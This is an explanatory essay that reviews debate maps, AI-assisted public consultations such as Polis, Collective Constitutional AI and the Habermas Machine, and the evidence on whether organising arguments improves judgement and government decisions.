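Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a language model. Siddarth had already called for "democratic participation in the governance of AI systems" in *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*.

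In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They ranked these by Polis's consensus score and took the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. After merging similar statements by hand, they trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias than the second across nine social dimensions and did about as well on language and maths.

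The organisers' choices affected the result. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to do so. They also set the limit of 95 ideas, and by selecting for consensus they left out many of the principles that people disagreed about. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions are subjective, and they published the anonymised data so that others could try different ones. They also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles.

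### Public consultations since 2025

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) says that understanding the results of a large consultation can take dozens of hours of skilled work. Newer projects use language models to speed this up.

In early 2025, Warren County in Kentucky asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas*. Nearly 8,000 people used Polis to share about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then summarised the results under 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

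According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), eight groups of volunteers then combined the public's ideas with their own and wrote recommendations. A consultancy and a steering committee turned these into nine priority initiatives, which the county government received on 30 April 2026. The initiatives include a universal childcare system, better-planned infrastructure and a larger convention centre.

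So the consultation reached a government plan, but it's hard to tell how much the votes changed the plan, because the volunteers also used their own ideas. Participants were self-selected and made up about 5% of a population of 150,000. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* promises "actionable insights in minutes rather than months". The summary may have been that quick, but the plan took about another year.

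Planners have since sorted the ideas by whether people broadly supported them, broadly opposed them or were divided. Sidewalks were popular, while nuclear energy was divisive. The planners can use this to predict where disputes will arise, but they would need something more like a debate map to find out what those disputes are about.

A national follow-up, "We the People", tried to avoid relying on volunteers. It recruited about 2,500 Americans, with five from every congressional district, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide*.

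Others want to bring systems like the Habermas Machine to larger groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the 100 statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, because a single summary of 1,000 opinions would be hard to check for accuracy.

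People would still need time to take part, and some may not want to. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but the representatives might make arguments that the people they represent don't hold, much as language models did when Kim and colleagues asked them to write opinion essays.

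### Combining the tools

Governments have already combined some of these methods. Austria ran five Polis conversations alongside its 2022 citizens' climate assembly, and more than 5,000 people took part in them, according to Gelauff.

A debate map could supply the opening statements for a Polis conversation. For a conversation about Diablo Canyon, the organisers could take at least one statement from each of the map's nine positions instead of inventing their own. Participants would then be less likely to miss an option because the organisers hadn't thought of it. Each statement could also link to the arguments for and against it, though reading those arguments before voting might change how people vote.

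The votes could in turn help the Society Library decide what to map first. Its analysts can't map everything in equal depth, so they could begin with the claims that divide people most. They would have to reserve some time for unpopular ideas, or they would miss another case like hydroxychloroquine. To help find such ideas, the Society Library could adopt Kialo's model of open contribution and let the public submit missing arguments for the analysts to check.

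Small groups could then use the Habermas Machine to draft recommendations, with the debate map as the vetted source for the AI expert. This would address the machine's lack of facts and give the map a use beyond browsing. But a mistake or slant in the map could affect the opening statements, the expert's answers and the final text.

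## Whether debate maps improve judgement and government decisions

Joyce expects debate maps to help because she thinks people reason badly when arguments and evidence are scattered or hidden. But two people could read everything about Diablo Canyon and still disagree. One might care more about the climate and the other about the risk to people living nearby. They might also disagree because one of them works at the plant, or because each trusts their own party.

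### Disagreements that information won't settle

Group loyalty is probably the hardest of these causes for a map to address, because it affects which evidence people accept. *Tea Party Health Narratives and Belief Polarization* describes directionally motivated reasoning, in which people process information to reach the conclusion they want. They look for evidence that supports that conclusion, find it more convincing, and argue against evidence that contradicts it. Party loyalty and ideology are the most common sources of this reasoning. Someone who reasons this way could use a debate map just to find arguments for their own side.

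Researchers also disagree about how much harm bad information does. MediaWell, a research review site run by the Social Science Research Council, describes an exchange of papers in 2025 and 2026 about whether misinformation drives mistrust and polarisation or is a symptom of them. If it's mostly a symptom, better information will help less than Joyce hopes.

Joyce's distinction between "is" and "ought" questions is a partial reply. She said on The Jim Rutt Show that what should happen to Diablo Canyon depends on people's values and circumstances as well as the facts. She thinks many people go straight to what should be done about climate change because they assume the factual questions are settled.

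A map can separate the two kinds of question. Suppose two officials disagree about closing the plant. If one expects gas to replace its electricity and the other expects solar, they have a factual disagreement, and a study of the power grid might help. If both expect gas, but only one thinks removing the risk of an accident is worth the extra pollution, another study of the grid won't help, and they'll have to compromise or vote. Knowing which kind of disagreement they have is useful even if neither changes their mind.

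However, this works only if people give their real reasons. An official who wants to protect local jobs may prefer to talk about clean energy, and the map will record that argument instead. Many claims also mix facts with values. "The plant is too dangerous" combines an estimate of how likely an accident is with a view about how much risk is acceptable, and an analyst has to notice this and split the claim in two.

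### Evidence from teaching

There is fairly good evidence that people reason better after learning to make argument maps. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. The students used software to map the arguments in philosophy papers, linking each conclusion to the reasons and objections below it. They spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises and received detailed feedback.

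Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. The researchers compared them with 56 other first-year students, most of whom had wanted to take it but couldn't get a place. Both groups took logical reasoning tests from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students averaged about 16 correct answers at the start and improved by 2.6, while the others improved by 0.5. Part of this difference was due to the seminar students' slightly lower starting scores. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated the seminar's benefit at about 1.5 questions.

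They also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 from a philosophy lecture course. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar gave the seminar students' essays an average of 7.5 for understanding the arguments, and the others 5.8.

It's hard to tell how much the maps contributed. The researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random, and the comparison group didn't get intensive training in analysing arguments without maps. The practice and feedback might have helped just as much as the maps. Cullen and colleagues also mention other recent studies of argument mapping that found only slight gains on the LSAT questions.

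The seminar is also very different from visiting the Society Library, where a visitor reads a map someone else made, perhaps for a few minutes, and gets no feedback. The Princeton instructors rarely explained the readings, because earlier research suggested people learn more from explanations they produce themselves. If so, the Society Library's analysts and student interns may learn more from a map than its readers do. Joyce says she has students research the opposite of what they believe about climate change, and that many have told her, unprompted, that the training changed how they see claims.

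Cullen and colleagues were also running laboratory experiments in which some people looked at ready-made diagrams of arguments and others read the same arguments in prose. These experiments come closer to what a reader of a debate map does.

### A trial with party supporters

*From shouting matches to argument maps* (Klein, Spada and Paulson, 2023) describes a trial in Italy in which supporters of a large political party proposed reforms to the national electoral law. The researchers compared an ordinary online forum with the Deliberatorium, a website where users add their ideas and arguments to a shared map.

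The Deliberatorium's purpose is much like the Society Library's. Participedia, a database of public participation projects, lists the problems with forums that the Deliberatorium was meant to solve. Forums arrange posts by time, which scatters material on one topic and leads people to repeat the same points. Users also gather with others who agree with them, and their arguments often lack evidence or logic.

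In *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate*, Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2018) found that the forum produced more activity and ideas than the argument map, and that forum users thought they had collaborated better. But map users made fewer self-referential arguments and were more likely to view and rate each other's posts. Calabretta (2014) seems to describe the same trial in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, but concluded that the type of tool didn't significantly affect how active people were or whether they stayed. So it's unclear how much the map reduced participation.

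The participants had to build the map as well as read it, which makes the Deliberatorium more like Kialo than the Society Library. They also all supported the same party, so the trial can't show how a map affects people on opposite sides. Participants did look at more of what others had written, which is encouraging for Joyce. But these findings are about the quality of the discussion, which can improve without leading people to a better conclusion.

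### Whether reading the other side backfires

Some psychologists have worried that showing people opposing arguments makes them more extreme. According to *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, research on motivated reasoning, including an influential 2006 study by the political scientists Taber and Lodge, predicts that people with strong prior views will move further from the other side after encountering its views.

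A well-known experiment by Nyhan and Reifler seemed to support this worry. According to *Nudges in a post-truth world*, participants read a mock news article in which President Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions included an official finding that it had no such weapons. Conservatives who read this correction believed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. Cook and Lewandowsky found something similar with climate change, according to *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment*. Scientific information strengthened liberals' belief in climate change and weakened conservatives' belief in it. One explanation is that the conservatives thought the information was fraudulent and took this as further evidence against climate change.

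Later studies have mostly failed to find this kind of backlash. Nyhan and Reifler didn't get the same result when they repeated their experiment a year later. *Processing political misinformation* reports two further experiments in which people believed false political claims less after reading an explanation than before. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* tested people's reactions to extreme news sites from the opposing camp and also found little backlash.

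Poor measurement may explain some of the earlier results. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* summarises a 2020 critique by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, who noted that most studies reporting a backlash had measured beliefs with a single question. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. However, *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* cites research in which Republicans became more conservative after seeing more liberal content, while Democrats who saw right-leaning content didn't move further left.

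So a debate map probably won't make most readers more extreme. But many of these experiments used corrections, which tell people that a belief is wrong. The Society Library doesn't do that, and a motivated reader of its maps will find plenty of arguments for their own side. The maps' links to evidence won't help much with a reader who thinks the evidence is fraudulent.

Avoiding a backlash is also a much weaker standard than improving judgement. None of these experiments used a Society Library map, but one that did would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to spend half an hour with either the Diablo Canyon map or ordinary news articles about the plant. They could then ask both groups to explain the best argument against their own view, test them on the facts, and measure their hostility towards opponents. The experiment would also show whether the maps reduce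 polarisation, which Joyce told Rutt she was interested in measuring.

### How a council would use micro-votes

Even if maps improve people's judgement, they can't affect a decision unless officials use them. Joyce's micro-voting tool is designed for this. Suppose a city council has to decide whether to replace a public car park with housing.

First, the Society Library's staff would gather arguments from everyone with a stake in the decision. FWD50's *More logical decisions in local gov* (2021), an announcement of one of Joyce's talks, lists internal memos, recorded interviews, newspaper coverage and emails as possible sources.

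Next, the staff would break the decision into smaller positions and arguments and sort these by topic. The economic arguments might include the cost of construction and the loss of parking fees. The staff would also separate objections to housing itself from objections to features of this plan, such as its height.

Each council member would then cast a micro-vote on every item, and the tool would total the votes by topic. A member who expected to oppose the housing might find they objected only to its height.

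That could be a useful discovery, but treating the totals as a decision has problems. Suppose the list has ten economic considerations and two environmental ones, and a member votes for the housing on seven of the economic ones and neither of the environmental ones. If every micro-vote counts equally, the housing wins seven to five. But if the staff had divided the same environmental concerns into eight items, it would have lost eleven to seven. Members could give each item a weight, but they would need to agree on the weights or each use their own.

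Combining the votes of several members creates another problem, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three members all think the housing is worth building only if the city can afford it and the roads can cope with the traffic. The first member thinks both are true, the second thinks only that the city can afford it, and the third thinks only that the roads can cope. Each condition has a two-to-one majority, so adding up the micro-votes suggests that the council should go ahead, even though two of the three members oppose the housing.

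For these reasons, the tool seems more useful for finding out where members disagree than for making the decision.

### What is known about its effects

Joyce has presented one case in which a council used the method. According to FWD50's announcement, a city council divided over a local issue applied a decision-making model she provided. The announcement describes the process as methodical, inclusive, informed and unbiased, but it doesn't identify the council, the issue or the decision, so an outsider can't ask the council members whether they agree or whether any of them changed their vote.

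Other descriptions of the tool add little evidence. Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), a directory of technology projects for government and public life, reports that someone called the tool's impact "mindset shattering" but doesn't say who. The directory also mentions plans to digitise the tool, link it to the Society Library's debate maps and eventually use it for national decisions. Joyce's speaker biography on InfoconDB, a database of conferences, says people have used the library's methods to analyse and produce legislation, but doesn't name any laws. In 2026 Deep Tech Week still listed decision-making models among the Society Library's services for councils.

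The Diablo Canyon map probably came too late to influence the main decision about the plant, so the state's change of mind isn't evidence that the map worked. PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant* dates the law seeking to extend the plant's operation to September 2022. Around December, Joyce told Rutt that her team had just finished the map. Someone could have seen an earlier version, though, and the map could still have helped officials decide how to carry out the law.

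A related approach in Oregon has better evidence behind it. Small panels of citizens study proposals before a public vote, and each panel writes a short statement of its main findings and the best arguments on both sides. Gastil (2022), in *Can Voters Trust Each Other*, argues that evidence from 2010 to 2018 shows such panels can be a trusted source of information for voters. Gastil also proposes an online process that could produce similar statements without bringing a panel together.

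This supports the idea that organising arguments can help the public. However, the Oregon panels choose the most important findings and the best arguments, which the Society Library avoids doing. Voters therefore have only a short statement to read, and they may also trust it because other citizens wrote it. A map of 5,000 arguments might be a good source for such a panel, but most voters would probably prefer the panel's statement.

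### The AI safety map

The Society Library announced in March 2023 that it was mapping arguments about AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. In June, a supporter posted *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map* (Filmer, 2023) on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. He invited experts to suggest papers, articles, group chats and positions that the map should cover. The Society Library was also hosting Tuesday-night events at the Internet Archive in San Francisco, where people could work on using AI to map knowledge.

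Joyce argued in a talk for the Foresight Institute that this kind of map would help newcomers gain expertise quickly and help researchers build on earlier work. This is plausible, because the arguments are spread across many places and often respond to one another. For example, some people argue that AI could soon match humans because computers now have about as much processing power as the brain. A common reply is that training an AI system is more like evolving a brain than running one, and so requires much more computing power. A newcomer who has read only the first argument might not know about the reply.

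Joyce identified turning ordinary prose into complete chains of reasoning as one technical difficulty. Writers often leave out steps they think are obvious. For example, someone might write that AI will become more intelligent than people and will therefore be hard to control. This assumes that less intelligent beings can't control more intelligent ones, which many critics reject. An analyst or a model has to add the missing step without changing what the writer meant.

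A map of arguments also can't easily show how much each argument matters. It can link the point about evolution to the claim about computing power, but a policymaker may want to know whether the point should push back the expected date of human-level AI by two years or thirty. The Society Library would need to add forecasts to answer that.

The project produced the Society Library's "Analysis of AI Debates", which You Are Not So Smart was linking to by July 2024. In 2025 the Society Library was still presenting its methods to researchers. Heterodox Academy's *Jamie Joyce from Society Library* (2025) advertised an online demonstration of its latest techniques that May.

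It's much less clear whether AI researchers or officials have used the map. Interest in a talk or demonstration doesn't show that anyone relied on the results. At least one person has since started from scratch with *Arguments Map*, a personal project under way in 2026 to map the arguments about AI risk so that people can work out where they stand. Its creator may not have known about the Society Library's work, or may have wanted something different, but the project suggests there is still demand for a good map.

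Even a very good map wouldn't resolve many of these disagreements. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* argues that most AI debates concern futures nobody has seen, so people fill the gaps in the evidence with philosophy, political intuitions or group identity. Their views on what a mind is, or on how society should act under uncertainty, affect their conclusions before they consider any technical arguments. A map could still show that two people disagree about a dozen AI policies mainly because they disagree about one of these questions.

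### Whether a map can keep up with AI

AI changes so quickly that parts of a map could be out of date before the staff publish it. The Society Library has already had this problem with COVID-19.

In a map of the AI debate, a claim about what the best current model can do may be wrong within months, while arguments about whether intelligent systems will tend to seek power, or whether governments should license them, can remain relevant for years. The staff could date the claims about current models and check them most often. Since a linked database records which arguments depend on which claims, it could also flag everything that needs review when a claim changes.

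Joyce's solution is automation. She told Rutt that she wanted tools that would collect and organise material as it appeared and show her analysts what still needed research, so that the library could answer questions in real time. Updating would then take much less work, but people would still have to check the results.

### Whether chatbots make maps unnecessary

Joyce told Rutt that debate maps are still useful though a chatbot can answer a question about AI policy in seconds, using recent sources. Many of the questions people ask are broad and debatable, she said, and a single answer hides this, in effect settling the debate without showing it. She would rather show people the range of answers, with the arguments and evidence for each, and let them choose.

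She also says she edited Wikipedia pages to see whether this would change Google's top answer to a question, and found that she could make the answer false. Someone who saw only that answer would have had little reason to suspect it was wrong.

Her reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Rutt had heard then that OpenAI's next model probably couldn't provide footnotes. Chatbots can now search the web and cite their sources, and a user can ask for the best arguments on every side. For someone who wants a quick introduction to a debate, asking a chatbot will often be more useful than browsing thousands of entries.

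Rutt also questioned whether people want every source. He said that reading seven papers to check one sentence is a lot of work, and that a good academic writer chooses the most relevant one for the reader. Joyce answered that the library could list all the sources and let readers filter and sort them. Rutt thought there was room for both approaches.

A map does have some advantages over a chatbot's answer. A chatbot user has to think to ask for other views, and even then the model may leave some out, as those tested by Kim and colleagues did. A chatbot may also give two council members different answers to the same question, whereas a map gives them the same page to discuss. If one of them finds a mistake in the map, the staff can correct it for everyone.

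These advantages matter most when a group has to make an important decision together and can spend time on it. They also depend on someone keeping the map accurate and up to date, since a current answer from a chatbot may be more useful than a map nobody has checked for two years. The Society Library could also give readers quick answers through a chatbot that draws on its maps, with instructions to show the competing positions and link to the evidence.
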